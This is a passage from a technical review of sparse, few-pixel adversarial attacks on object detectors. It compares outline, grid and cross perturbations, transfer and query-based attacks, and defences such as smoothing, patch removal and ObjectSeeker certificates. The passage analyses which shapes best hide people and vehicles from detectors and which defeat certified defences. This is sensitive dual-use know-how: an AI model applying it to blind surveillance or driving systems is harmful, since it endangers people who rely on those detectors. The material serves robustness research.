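Unlike the contest's budget, this one also grows with the object. For a person who covers 12,000 pixels, 5% is 600 pixels, or 0.24% of a contest image. For a person who fills half the image, it is 6,250 pixels, more than the contest's whole budget.

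### Other objects, driving scenes and other goals

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 other COCO objects and on 1,000 people or vehicles from each of two driving datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100K. They also tried to make the detectors mislabel the people in the first experiment. The detection rates after attack for Faster R-CNN and DETR were:

| Test | Detector | 2 by 2 grid | Fixed outline | PGD₀ | Sampled outline |
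|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other COCO objects | Faster R-CNN | 12.1 | 9.4 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| | DETR | 45.0 | 18.8 | 18.0 | 5.6 |
| Cityscapes | Faster R-CNN | 22.9 | 21.4 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| | DETR | 71.8 | 22.4 | 31.4 | 2.1 |
| BDD100K | Faster R-CNN | 17.5 | 14.8 | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| | DETR | 64.6 | 29.6 | 43.7 | 8.0 |
| Mislabelling people | Faster R-CNN | 24.7 | 7.4 | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| | DETR | 70.8 | 19.8 | 14.2 | 4.9 |

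On DETR, the outline beats the grid by a large margin in every test. On Faster R-CNN, its lead is 18.6 points in the tests on people but only 1.5 to 2.7 points in the others. Zhang and colleagues attribute the stronger results on people to the more precise part segmentation. The lines that this segmentation adds inside the body could also explain them, as could other differences between people and objects such as buses and chairs. Attacking the same people once with the silhouette alone and once with all the part boundaries, at equal pixel counts, would separate these explanations.

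The results for mislabelling and box-shifting also partly measure vanishing. In the mislabelling test, a detection counts only if the class is correct, so an attack also succeeds if it removes the box. The box-shifting test uses a variant of IoU that also penalises a wrong centre or shape, and a missing box scores zero. On Faster R-CNN, the fixed outline lowered the average score from 0.87 to 0.10. An attack that hid 90% of the people and left every other box untouched would score about 0.09, so the low score is not evidence that the attack moved many boxes.

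### Why some detectors resist better

Besides the weakness of one-stage detectors, Zhang and colleagues highlight that a Swin Transformer backbone made Mask R-CNN harder to fool. They also point out that the original DETR was much harder to fool than its two successors, which are more accurate on ordinary images.

Their main explanation for both is the receptive field. Swin computes attention in windows of at least 7 by 7 positions, while ResNet-50, the convolutional backbone it replaced, uses filters 3 positions wide. DETR's attention covers the whole feature map, whereas Deformable DETR uses a small number of sampled points. DAB-DETR, which adjusts its attention to the size of the box, falls in between. Their resistance to the outline attack follows the same order.

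With three detectors, any given order has a one in six chance of appearing by accident. The Swin result also isn't uniform, because the square patch and the small grid hid slightly more people from the Swin version than from the ResNet one. Wu and colleagues credited *small* receptive fields for Faster R-CNN's resistance.

Zhang and colleagues offer a second explanation. DETR was trained with cross-entropy, while its two successors were trained with focal loss, which concentrates training on objects that are hard to classify. The different confidence thresholds can't be the cause, because the successors' lower threshold of 0.3 makes them harder to fool.

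One could test this directly by retraining DETR several times with its attention limited to windows of different widths, keeping the loss, backbone and training images the same, and then running the same attack on each version. If the receptive field explains the pattern, the detection rate after the attack should rise with the width of the window. Changing only the loss would test the other explanation. But the pattern concerns attacks that change few pixels. Yahn's AFOG, which makes faint changes, was effective on all twelve detection transformers it was tested on.

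### Rivals since 2024

No independent group seems to have repeated the outline comparison, but several later studies are relevant. In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) search for minimal sufficient sets, which are small groups of pixels that still produce a detection when a neutral value replaces everything else. About 62% of these sets extended beyond the object's box, so the detectors were using the background as well as the object. This could be one reason changes at the object's edge, which affect both, do more damage than changes inside it.

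Their attack, BlackCAtt, adds noise to pixels from this set without using gradients. On YOLOv11 with a fixed cap on visible distortion, two versions of the attack removed 28.4% and 32.7% of detections, while noise in a band around the edge of the box removed 10.0%. This suggests that an attacker gains little by adding noise along the edge of the box when no segmentation is available. It doesn't refute ASC, because the band follows the rectangle and may miss the object's outline entirely.

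Navaratnarajah and colleagues also tested whether such a prior helps a strong scattered attack. Sparse-RS, limited to 0.5% of the image, removed 76.9% of detections when it could choose any pixels and 64.1% when it had to stay within the sufficient set. The restricted attack was much less visible and needed fewer queries (268 on average instead of 432), but finding the set takes another 2,125 or so queries. Such a prior can evidently weaken an attack whose search is already good. The same trade-off may apply to ASC, though the sufficient set isn't an outline.

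Other groups learn a shape instead of copying the object's. Wei and colleagues' infrared attack starts from random values anywhere on the object and adjusts them until the mask converges. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) uses smooth blocks bounded by Bézier curves, again to hide people from infrared cameras, and aims for one design that works on many people without further adjustment.

Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, isolate the effect of shape by using plain white patches. They describe a closed curve as a sum of rotating terms,

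F(τ) = Σ c_k e^{ikτ}, with k from −K to K

where τ runs from 0 to 2π and the complex numbers c_k set the size and phase of each term. With K = 10, 42 real numbers define the shape. The number of times the curve winds around a pixel tells whether the pixel lies inside, and this count has a usable gradient, so the attack can adjust the curve directly. In one example, a learned shape lowered YOLOv3's confidence in a person to 15.9%, while a rectangle, ellipse, triangle and star of similar area left it above 93%. The contour of a patch can therefore fool a detector without any adversarial texture. But the patch may extend over 60% of the box's width and height, or up to 36% of its area, far more than ASC's 5%.

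*A Local Adversarial Attack with a Maximum Aggregated Region Sparseness Strategy* (2025) contradicts one of ASC's findings. ASC became stronger when its pixels scattered, but this attack, which selects parts of a simulated vehicle's surface to repaint, worked poorly with fragmented regions once the texture had been optimised. It therefore includes a term that rewards adjacent parts. The viewpoint probably explains the difference. ASC fits its pixels to a single photograph, but the paint on the vehicle has to work from many angles and distances, where isolated specks blur or disappear.

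## What the two limits do to success rates

Huang and colleagues ran RPAttack on the contest images with and without the limit of ten regions. Both versions could change up to 2% of the pixels and had full access to YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN. The table gives the average contest score per image, with a maximum of 2 for each detector. The last stage of the attack, "points removal", restores pixels it no longer needs.

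| Version | YOLOv4 | Faster R-CNN | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten regions | 1.615 | 1.512 | 3.127 |
| Ten regions, with points removal | 1.627 | 1.522 | 3.149 |
| No region limit | 1.723 | 1.721 | 3.444 |
| No region limit, with points removal | 1.789 | 1.784 | 3.573 |

The region limit lowers the complete attack's score by 0.424 points, or 12%. The drop could come from extra changed pixels or from boxes that the detectors still output. Without the limit, RPAttack hid 99.9% of the objects from YOLOv4 and 99.6% from Faster R-CNN, and changed an average of 0.42% of the pixels.

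Huang and colleagues don't give these figures for the version with ten regions, but the scores narrow them down. To average 1.627 on YOLOv4, the attack must have changed at most 0.75% of the pixels on average. If YOLOv4 still lost nearly all its boxes, and the number of changed pixels was similar from image to image, Faster R-CNN lost about 94% of its boxes. About three quarters of the missing points would then come from the extra pixels, and the rest from boxes that Faster R-CNN still reported.

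Points removal adds 0.129 points without the limit but only 0.022 with it, probably because restoring a pixel can split a region in two. If it left the number of boxes unchanged, it restored about 320 pixels per image without the limit and 55 with it.

### Placements that gain from the limit

Huang and colleagues also tested parts of their method on photographs of sheep from Pascal VOC 2007. The table shows the percentage of boxes removed. The three simple placements used the full 2% budget, so their results differ only in how many boxes they removed.

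| Placement | Detector | No region limit | Ten regions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | YOLOv4 | 98.5 | 87.4 | −11.1 |
| | Faster R-CNN | 87.7 | 60.4 | −27.3 |
| Centres of boxes | YOLOv4 | 98.0 | 98.7 | +0.7 |
| | Faster R-CNN | 72.9 | 81.6 | +8.7 |
| Largest gradients | YOLOv4 | 94.3 | 98.9 | +4.6 |
| | Faster R-CNN | 89.2 | 95.0 | +5.8 |
| Complete RPAttack | YOLOv4 | 100.0 | 99.7 | −0.3 |
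| | Faster R-CNN | 100.0 | 98.4 | −1.6 |

Without the region limit, changing 2% of the pixels is ample for attacking YOLOv4. Even with randomly placed pixels, the attack removed 98.5% of the detector's boxes, so its success must come mostly from the gradient steps that set the colours.

The limit on connected regions lowers the success rate of random placement the most, probably because a few patches can miss the sheep entirely. If a sheep's box covers 5% of the image, randomly scattered pixels change about 2% of the box wherever it is. Ten small patches with random centres have a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of all being centred outside the box.

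Gradient-based placement, by contrast, improves under the limit. Every mask with at most ten regions is also allowed without the limit, so a perfect search would do at least as well without it. The improvement therefore shows that the simple gradient ranking led to poor choices when the pixels could be scattered freely, not that connected pixels are inherently stronger. Huang and colleagues similarly conclude from the results without the limit that an attack can't accurately identify the important pixels at the start.

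Grouping pixels could correct some of these errors by averaging them. Suppose that changing a pixel has an average effect of 1.0 in area A and 0.8 in area B, but the gradient's estimate for each pixel has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. A single pixel from A then ranks above one from B only 53% of the time. If the attack compares the averages of 100 pixels from each area, and the errors are independent, A ranks higher 76% of the time.

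Changing connected pixels may have a combined effect that a ranking of single pixels misses. When a 3×3 filter covers one isolated changed pixel, eight of its nine input values are still original, whereas inside a patch the attacker controls all nine. The gradient computed on the unaltered image doesn't capture this because it estimates the effect of changing each pixel alone.

However, the evidence for a real benefit is weak. The test covers one kind of animal, and Huang and colleagues report neither the number of images nor the spread between runs. Two pairs of rows in their results give a rough idea of that spread. The rows in each pair differ only in whether the attack balances the two detectors, and as noted earlier, the printed balancing formula does almost nothing. If the program used that formula, the paired rows are nearly repeat runs. They differ by at most one percentage point,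 which is less than the gains of 4.6 and 5.8 points.

The results for patches at the centres of boxes are a more serious problem. The share of boxes removed from Faster R-CNN rose by 8.7 points under the limit of ten regions, but that limit should make no difference to an image with three separate sheep, which needs only three patches. Unless many of the photographs show large flocks, something else must have changed between the two tests, perhaps the shape of the patches. That unreported change could also explain the gain in gradient-based placement.

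The complete attack shows the effect of the region limit more clearly because it can revise its mask. With the limit, it hid slightly fewer sheep and changed 0.62% of the pixels instead of 0.33%. On the contest images, the share of changed pixels rose from 0.42% to at most 0.75%. Under the region limit, an attacker with the detectors' weights must therefore change up to about twice as many pixels and fails to hide a small share of the objects it could otherwise hide.

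### Hiding every object with 0.32% of the pixels

RPAttack's best-known result is on the complete VOC 2007 test set, where Huang and colleagues report that it hid all objects from both detectors while changing an average of 0.45% of the pixels, or 0.32% after points removal. In a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, 0.32% is 600 pixels.

This result apparently has no region limit, though the abstract doesn't mention this. The paper introduces the limit only for the contest images, and the unlimited attack on sheep changed almost the same share of pixels (0.33%), which supports this reading. The paper gives no result for the complete VOC test set with a limit of ten regions.

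Huang and colleagues also compare mAP, which RPAttack reduced from 81.7 to zero. DPatch left an mAP of about 1.4, with an average precision of 9.09 for dogs, people and sofas and almost nothing for the other 17 classes. The VOC 2007 measure averages precision at eleven levels of recall, so a class can score 9.09 if its most confident detection is correct and all the others are wrong. The difference between 1.4 and zero is therefore weak evidence of which attack is stronger.

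### Transfer to detectors the attacker hasn't seen

Bao's crosses scored about 2,784 out of 4,000 points on the contest's two known detectors and 356 out of 4,000 on the two hidden ones, or an average of 0.178 per image and hidden detector. The score on YOLOv4 shows that the crosses usually changed few enough pixels to earn a factor between 1.61 and 2. If pixel use was similar in all images, the hidden detectors lost only 9% to 11% of their boxes, while YOLOv4 lost at least 80%.

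Even this may overstate the transfer, because the contest score can't fall below zero. Suppose a detector normally reports ten boxes, loses one in half the altered images and gains one in the other half. The average number of boxes hasn't changed, but the formula counts 5% of them as removed. Testing crosses in random colours would have shown how much of the score came from such fluctuations. Bao calls the transferability "considerable" and notes that he used no technique to improve it.

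Zhang and colleagues tested transfer with their outline masks on 1,000 COCO images and 15 detectors that the attack hadn't used. They computed the perturbations on two different groups of three detectors. The older group consisted of Faster R-CNN, SSD and YOLOv3, and the newer one of Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone, YOLOX and DETR. The masks covered about 15% of each object's area, three times the budget in the white-box tests. (The abstract gives about 10%.)

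The table shows how far each pattern lowered the detection rate, in percentage points, averaged over the 15 detectors. Before the attack, the detectors found 94.5% of the objects on average. Zhang and colleagues report the two averages for the outline, and the others are calculated from their results for each detector.

| Pattern | Made on the older group | Made on the newer group |
|---|---|---|
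| One square | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Four squares | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Small grid | 11.1 | 5.9 |
| 2 by 2 grid | 14.6 | 8.7 |
| Strip | 14.6 | 6.9 |
| Outline | 22.3 | 12.4 |

The outline transferred best in 29 of the 30 comparisons. The exception was CornerNet, which found 80.7% of the objects after the outline attack and 77.2% after the strip attack when both attacks came from the older group. Even with the best pattern, unseen detectors still found an average of 72% of the objects in one case and 82% in the other.

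The averages combine very different results for individual detectors. With masks from the older group, Dynamic R-CNN's detection rate fell from 94.2% to 55.9%, while DetectoRS's fell only from 98.6% to 94.4%. Dynamic R-CNN is closely related to Faster R-CNN, one of the three source detectors, so an "unseen" detector can still be similar to a source detector.

The results for Mask R-CNN suggest that sharing a backbone matters more than sharing the rest of the design. Masks from the older group, which includes Faster R-CNN with the same ResNet-50 backbone, lowered its detection rate by 32 points. Masks from the newer group lowered it by only 10 points, although that group includes Mask R-CNN itself with a different backbone. The other two detectors in each group also differ, so the comparison is uncontrolled and only suggestive.

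Perturbations made on the newer group may also transfer less well because those detectors are harder to fool. If the attack often failed on DETR and the Swin model, there was less of an effect to transfer. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many objects the perturbations hid from the source detectors.

### Why few pixels may transfer poorly

An attack that keeps the number of changed pixels low drops any change it doesn't need to fool the source detector, which is the one used to compute the attack. Suppose two detectors each report an object with 0.9 confidence, the threshold is 0.5, and the attacker can compute the attack on only one of them. The table shows how much each of three changes lowers the confidence.

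| Change | Known detector | Hidden detector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Changes A and B lower the known detector's confidence to 0.4, so it no longer detects the object. An attack that tries to change fewer pixels therefore drops C, but the hidden detector still detects the object with a confidence of 0.75. Keeping C would have lowered that to 0.45, and the hidden detector would have missed the object too. The contest score encourages dropping changes that aren't needed to fool the known detectors, and RPAttack's points removal is designed to do this.

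Thin shapes have a further disadvantage if the hidden detector resizes images differently from the one the attacker knows. The attacker can adjust the colours of a one-pixel line to suit the known detector's interpolation, but resizing to a different input size blends the line with different neighbouring pixels.

Perturbations without a pixel budget can also transfer poorly. In *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested three attacks that used Faster R-CNN's gradients and could alter the whole image. On 100 COCO images, the attacks lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 0.51 to 0.05 or less. The same altered images lowered YOLOv3's mAP only from 0.45 to between 0.40 and 0.43. For ATSS and FCOS, mAP fell from 0.54 to between 0.39 and 0.51.

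So a small number of pixels can't be the only reason the attacks transfer poorly. Measuring its effect would require comparing attacks that have different pixel budgets but are equally successful on the source detector, and neither Bao nor Zhang and colleagues did that.

Computing a perturbation on several detectors helps because changes that affect only one of them lose importance. A simple model illustrates the gain. Suppose that the gradients of any two detectors have the same variance and a correlation of ρ. The average gradient of n detectors then has a correlation of

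ρ√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

with the gradient of a detector outside the group. If ρ is 0.2, the correlation is 0.20 with one source detector, 0.26 with two and 0.29 with three. It can never exceed √ρ, or 0.45, however many detectors the attacker adds.

Some real detectors are more alike than others, so the choice of detectors matters as well as their number. Zhang and colleagues used two groups of three detectors, and one group produced nearly twice the average drop of the other. A larger group also uses more of a tight budget, because each detector may need some pixels that the others don't.

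The AnalytiCup winners gained about 1,000 points by attacking both known detectors instead of one. Much of that gain may have come from the known detector they hadn't attacked before, so it doesn't show how much attacking a group of detectors helps an attack transfer to other detectors.

### Attacks that can only query the detector

An attacker who can send images to a detector and see its output doesn't have to rely on transfer, but the output contains only the reported boxes and their scores. A contest image has 750,000 colour values, so testing each one separately would take 750,000 queries. Query attacks therefore change many pixels at once and keep the changes that help the attack.

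Liang and colleagues give two reasons why a query-based attack needs more queries for a detector than for a classifier. First, boxes can reappear once NMS no longer deletes them, and this problem is worse in a query-based attack because the attacker can't see those boxes beforehand. Second, the attacker has many more targets. Liang and colleagues compare an image's d pixels with the roughly d² boxes that pairs of pixels can define, but this exaggerates the difference because detectors score thousands of candidate boxes, not billions.

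Their attack, Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack (PRFA), works by random search:

1. Use the detector's reported boxes, or another detector's output, to find areas likely to contain objects.
2. Pick several random squares in those areas, starting with four at a time and later using only one.
3. Change the colours in each square by a small fixed amount, with opposite signs in its two halves.
4. Query the detector and keep the change if it makes the boxes fit the objects less well or lowers the scores.

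The opposite signs are meant to make the detector split an object into several wrong boxes. With a cap of 4,000 queries, PRFA lowered mAP as follows:

| Detector | mAP before | mAP after | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.51 | 0.21 | 3,331 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 2,949 |
| ATSS | 0.54 | 0.20 | 3,500 |
| FCOS | 0.54 | 0.23 | 3,395 |

Many attacks must have run out of queries, because the average query counts are close to the cap. NES, a method that estimates the gradient from random changes, lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN only from 0.51 to 0.49 with 4,000 queries.

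PRFA limits each colour change to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 but does not limit how many pixels it changes. When Navaratnarajah and colleagues later used it to create false boxes on YOLO11n, it altered about 99% of the colour values. PRFA's results therefore show how many queries it takes to attack a detector, but not what an attacker can do with few pixels.

The perturbations PRFA made on Faster R-CNN also transferred much better than those from the three gradient-based attacks, lowering mAP to 0.22 on YOLOv3, 0.30 on ATSS and 0.27 on FCOS. Random squares may transfer better because a search without gradients can't fit them as closely to the detector it attacks.

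### Few pixels and a limited number of queries

Sparse-RS, the random search over sets of pixels described earlier, does have a pixel budget. The paper that introduced it, *Sparse-RS* (2020), argues that random search suits sparse attacks because even gradient-based methods struggle with a limit on the number of pixels. But according to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, choosing changes at random takes many queries when a gradient would point to the right change.

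Navaratnarajah and colleagues adapted Sparse-RS to detectors and allowed it to change 0.5% of the colour values. If it changes all three channels of each pixel it alters, that is 0.5% of the pixels, a quarter of the contest budget. The table gives the percentage of attacks that removed a detection from YOLO11n, with the average number of queries in brackets. It also includes results for Sparse-RS and BlackCAtt, both restricted to the minimal sufficient sets described earlier. BlackCAtt adds soft spots of noise and uses the detector's confidence to improve them.

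| Images | Sparse-RS, any pixels | Sparse-RS, sufficient set | BlackCAtt, sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detection | 76.9% (432) | 64.1% (268) | 58.2% (133) |
| Several detections | 13.0% (383) | 13.1% (423) | 16.0% (189) |

The query counts look low because they evidently leave out failed attacks. Each attack could run for 3,500 iterations, and 23.1% of the unrestricted attacks on single detections failed. If the failed attacks used all their iterations with one query each, they would contribute 809 queries to the average, more than the entire reported average of 432. Including them would raise the average to about 1,140 queries per attempt, or nearly 1,500 per success. For images with several detections, the same calculation gives about 3,100 queries per attempt and 24,000 per success. The restricted attacks also need about 2,125 queries to find the sufficient set.

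The unrestricted attack's success rate falls from 76.9% to 13.0% on images with several detections, although the main text describes the results for these images as similar to the others. It doesn't specify whether success on these images means removing one object or all of them. If it means all, and each object disappeared independently in 76.9% of attacks, a rate of 13% would correspond to about eight objects. Fewer objects could produce the same drop, because they have to share the pixel budget.

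The size of this test is unclear too. The text describes 200 images, but 200 attacks can't produce a rate of 13.1%. BlackCAtt's three-point lead over Sparse-RS on these images is therefore hard to judge, although BlackCAtt needed fewer queries for its successful attacks.

Scattered pixels also break any strict region limit. Sparse-RS starts by changing pixels at random. If it changes 0.5% of the pixels in a 640 by 640 image, about 96% of those 2,048 pixels have no changed neighbour, which makes almost 2,000 separate regions. Sparse-RS can also place patches, which would satisfy a region limit, but Navaratnarajah and colleagues didn't test that version on detectors.

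### Newer YOLO models and transformer detectors

On RT-DETR, a faster descendant of DETR, Navaratnarajah and colleagues' three sparse attacks removed only 17% to 18% of single detections. Creating false boxes was much easier, with success rates above 80% for most of the methods they tried. Changing an object's label was hardest, and almost all methods succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, if at all.

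RT-DETR's resistance to vanishing attacks also complicates Liang and colleagues' explanation of why attacks on detectors need many queries. The model doesn't use NMS, so it has no discarded boxes that could reappear, yet it resisted these attacks better than YOLO11n, which does use NMS. Another of RT-DETR's output slots may still detect an object after the attack suppresses the first, but no overlap filter is involved.

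The models differ in size as well as architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the transformer. YOLO11n is the smallest model in its series, while the RT-DETR model was a large one. A larger YOLO11 model might have been harder to attack.

No known test from 2025 or 2026 applies both a pixel budget and a region limit to a current detector, though one may exist. PatchBandit, the 2026 query attack described earlier, comes close because it always changes a single square region. Its median patch was well above the contest's 2% pixel limit on YOLOv5 and YOLOS but only 0.9% on Faster R-CNN, so at least half of the Faster R-CNN patches would have met both contest limits. However, PatchBandit only had to lower the confidence of the image's top class, and Faster R-CNN dates from 2015.

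## Defences against attacks that change few pixels

Every defence assumes something about the pixels an attacker changes. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, can try to violate that assumption, so a test without such an attacker shows little about the defence's security.

| Defence | What it assumes about the changed pixels | Adaptive attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing and compression | They are fine detail that a filter weakens | Tested, on Faster R-CNN |
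| Training on attacked images | They resemble those used in training | Tested, on classifiers |
| Finding and removing patches | They form an area that looks unusual | Not in the 2025 comparison below |
| Masking with a certificate | They fit behind one of a fixed set of masks | Covered by a proof |
| Random ablation | There are at most k of them, anywhere | Covered by a proof, for classifiers |
| Context checks | They produce results that don't fit the scene | Tested, and the attacker usually won |
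| Tests on batches of images | They shift the statistics of the network's features | Tested, on classifiers |

### Smoothing, compression and a different training loss

In their study of outlines, Zhang and colleagues also attacked Faster R-CNN with four defences, tested one at a time. Under their strongest attack, the sampled outline, the undefended detector found 2.0% of people. Gaussian smoothing raised this to 4.3%, bilateral filtering to 5.6% and JPEG compression to 7.9%. Even the best defence, a changed training loss, raised it only to 15.7%.

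Smoothing was less effective in the study than one might expect, because the attacker computed the colours with the filter in place. A full Gaussian filter with the study's σ of 4 pixels reduces an isolated changed pixel to 1% of its strength and a line one pixel thick to 10%, while the centre of a 30 by 30 block keeps nearly all of its strength. But neighbouring changes add up when the filter blends them, so the attacker can choose colours whose blurred sum still fools the detector.

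A bilateral filter also averages neighbouring pixels but gives less weight to those with a different colour, which preserves edges. The study used a colour setting of 1.5. If colour values ran from 0 to 1, a neighbour that differs by the full range in one channel gets 80% of the weight it would get if its colour matched, so the filter is close to an ordinary blur.

Attacking a detector defended by JPEG compression takes an extra step because JPEG rounds numbers. If it rounds 4.3 to 4, a slight increase in the input doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero. An ordinary gradient attack then gets stuck, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. Zhang and colleagues avoided this with BPDA (Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation), a technique from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. The attack runs the defence as usual when it computes the detector's output, but replaces the defence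 with a similar smooth function when it computes the gradient.

The changed loss, called Probabilistically Compact Loss, trains the detector to leave larger gaps between the probabilities of different classes. It adds no rounding or filtering, so the attack needed no such replacement. The table shows the percentage of people still detected.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Changed loss |
|---|---|---|
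| None | 98.3 | 97.6 |
| One square | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| Four squares | 76.4 | 81.0 |
| Small grid | 46.9 | 58.8 |
| 2 by 2 grid | 28.3 | 45.1 |
| Strip | 16.8 | 42.8 |
| Fixed outline | 9.7 | 28.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 13.1 | 22.4 |
| PGD₀ | 8.8 | 18.0 |
| Sampled outline | 2.0 | 15.7 |

The changed loss helps most against long connected shapes. Under ordinary training, the fixed outline hides about as many people as the two scattered attacks do. With the changed loss, the detector finds 6 to 10 more people in 100 against the fixed outline than against the scattered attacks.

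A median filter, which the study didn't include, would work better against thin lines. It replaces each pixel with the median value in the window around it. When a 3 by 3 window is centred on a straight line one pixel thick, only three of its nine pixels have changed, so on a plain background the filter removes the line completely. An adaptive attacker could use lines two pixels thick, which fill six of the nine pixels and survive if their colours are similar, but this would double the number of changed pixels for the same length.

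### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training computes an attack on each training image and then adjusts the network's weights so that the network still gives the right answer on the attacked image. If each attack takes 40 gradient steps, as in the first tests of HNM-PGD, training needs roughly 41 times as many passes through the network as ordinary training.

Zhang and colleagues left out adversarial training because they wanted to compare different attacks on the same defended detector. They don't elaborate, but the problem is probably that a detector trained against one attack would resist that attack better than the others. For example, the classifier trained against Sparse-PGD resisted 20 scattered pixels far better than a single 5 by 5 square. Conversely, a detector trained only on square patches might fail against crosses or outlines.

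Most work on defending detectors has concerned patches. *ObjectSeeker*, by Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), describes several earlier attempts. One limited how much YOLOv2 could use an object's surroundings, which made the detector more robust to a patch in the corner of the image. Another added adversarial patches to the training images and trained the detector to report them as objects. *ARMOR* (2026) addresses robust training for aerial photographs, where there are few training images.

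### Finding and removing patches

A second group of defences looks for the changed pixels and blanks them out before the detector runs. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) includes two such methods for detectors, "Segment and Complete" and "Adversarial Pixel Masking". Another method, Jedi, searches for areas of high entropy, where pixel values are unusually hard to predict from one another.

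Xiang and colleagues warn that defences of this kind have no formal guarantee, and that adaptive attackers have broken many similar defences for classifiers. If a defence removes high-entropy areas, for example, the attacker can add an entropy penalty to the loss and look for a smoother patch that still fools the detector.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares nine defences without guarantees and two with them, using one, two and three patches. Most defences got slightly worse as the number of patches rose. ObjectSeeker, which has a guarantee, declined less than the others, but PAD and NutNet, which don't, did better overall and kept average precision above 80% throughout. The patches came from T-SEA, an attack designed to transfer between detectors. They weren't designed to evade PAD or NutNet, so the comparison doesn't show which defence would work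 best against an attacker who knows it.

Three patches are also far fewer than the ten regions the AnalytiCup allowed. *SpaNN* (2025) is designed to detect several patches at once. It applies a range of thresholds, rather than just one, to a saliency map, which marks the pixels that affect the network most. This could help when an image contains both strong and weak patches, because a threshold high enough to isolate the strong ones would miss the weak ones.

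These methods may miss thin lines. A program trained to find solid squares may overlook a line one pixel thick, and a line crossing a 30 by 30 window changes only 30 of its 900 pixels, so it has little effect on a measure averaged over the window. But once the program has found the line, removing it is easy, because the unchanged pixels on either side show what the original colours probably were.

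### How a masking certificate works

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed on a particular image. ObjectSeeker provides one for patches that hide objects, and it works with any existing detector:

1. Draw 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, evenly spaced.
2. For each line, make one copy with everything on one side blanked out and another with the other side blanked out. This gives 120 copies.
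3. Run the detector on the original image and on every copy.
4. Discard a box found on a copy if a box of the same class from the original image covers more than 60% of it. Merge the remaining boxes that overlap heavily, and report them together with the boxes from the original.

The certificate depends on the copies in which the blank half covers the whole patch. These copies contain none of the attacker's pixels, so the detector's output on them is the same whatever colours the attacker chose. Xiang and colleagues certify an object if, for every position the patch could take, at least one copy hides the patch completely and still yields a suitable box on the object.

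The attacker can still influence the fourth step by making the detector report a false box on the original image, so that the program discards the good box. The proof limits the damage. If b is the true box, m the box from the masked copy and τ the 60% limit, any box that displaces m must cover more than this share of the object:

(τ · |m| − |m outside b|) / |b|

where |·| means area. Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the detector finds its left half, 50 by 100 pixels, on a masked copy. A false box can displace that one only if it covers more than 0.6 × 5,000 = 3,000 pixels of it, or 30% of the object. The program then reports the false box, which has the right class and covers part of the object, so the object hasn't disappeared.

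This guarantee is weak. In the main tests, a box of the right class counts if it covers any part of the object, so even a box around the entire image would count. For a stricter guarantee, which requires an IoU above 0.5, Xiang and colleagues report certified shares of about 50% on VOC and 40% on COCO, but only for patches far from the object.

The table shows the percentage of objects certified against one square patch that covers 1% of the image. "Far" means the patch is more than a tenth of the image's width and height away from the object, and "over" means it touches the object's box. Xiang and colleagues set the confidence thresholds so that the detectors found 80% of the VOC objects and 60% of the COCO objects without an attack.

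| Images | Detector | Far | Close | Over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | YOLOR | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| | Mask R-CNN with Swin | 68.0 | 55.2 | 22.5 |
| COCO | YOLOR | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| | Mask R-CNN with Swin | 34.9 | 24.8 | 11.7 |

The defence reduces ordinary accuracy only slightly. On COCO, YOLOR's average precision fell from 70.3 to 69.3. However, the defence requires much more computation, since the detector runs 121 times per image. With eight graphics processors and other speedups, Xiang and colleagues reduced the delay to 40 milliseconds per VOC image.

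The last column is the relevant one for most of the attacks in the contest, because crosses, grids and outlines all lie on the object. In that column, between 12% and 23% of objects were certified. The detector may still find an object without a certificate, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Thin lines and ten regions

ObjectSeeker can run without knowing the patch's shape, but its certificate depends on that shape. Xiang and colleagues tested rectangles with side ratios up to 16 to 1, again covering 1% of the image. The share of VOC objects certified against patches on the object stayed between 16.8% and 21.3%. In a contest image, the narrowest of these rectangles would be about 200 pixels long and 12.5 pixels wide.

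This method easily defends against a single vertical line one pixel thick. If the line runs through the middle of an object, blanking out the image from its left edge to just past the line leaves almost half the object visible. A cross whose arms reach all four sides of the object's box is much harder to defend against, because every vertical or horizontal cut through the box also cuts an arm and leaves changed pixels on both sides. The only copies without changed pixels are those that show none of the object. The same is true of a grid that spans the box, a diagonal from corner to corner, and the object's own outline.

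This certificate therefore depends on the size of the smallest upright rectangle that contains the whole shape. A cross of 399 pixels can be as hard to certify against as a solid square of 40,000. The certificate offers no protection against such a cross, even though the cross counts as a single connected region and uses a small part of the contest's budget.

The published guarantee also assumes only one patch. To extend it to two, Xiang and colleagues combined masks in pairs and tested two patches that each covered 0.5% of the image. On 200 VOC images, they certified 51.7% of objects when the patches were far from the object, 24.6% when they were close and 5.1% when they lay on it. There were too many possible pairs of positions to check them all, so the test covered only one in 2,500. The figures may therefore be too high, because an unchecked pair could have invalidated some of the certificates.

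Combining more masks could in principle deal with ten regions. If each mask blanks out the image on one side of a line, any combination leaves a single rectangle visible. Thirty lines in each direction allow 246,016 such rectangles, and ten lines allow 4,356. A rectangle could avoid all the changed pixels by showing a quarter of the object between the arms of a cross, or the area inside a simple outline. But the program would have to run the detector on every rectangle, and the detector would have to recognise the object from a quarter of it or less. Against a 2 by 2 grid of four evenly spaced lines, the detector would see about a ninth of the object.

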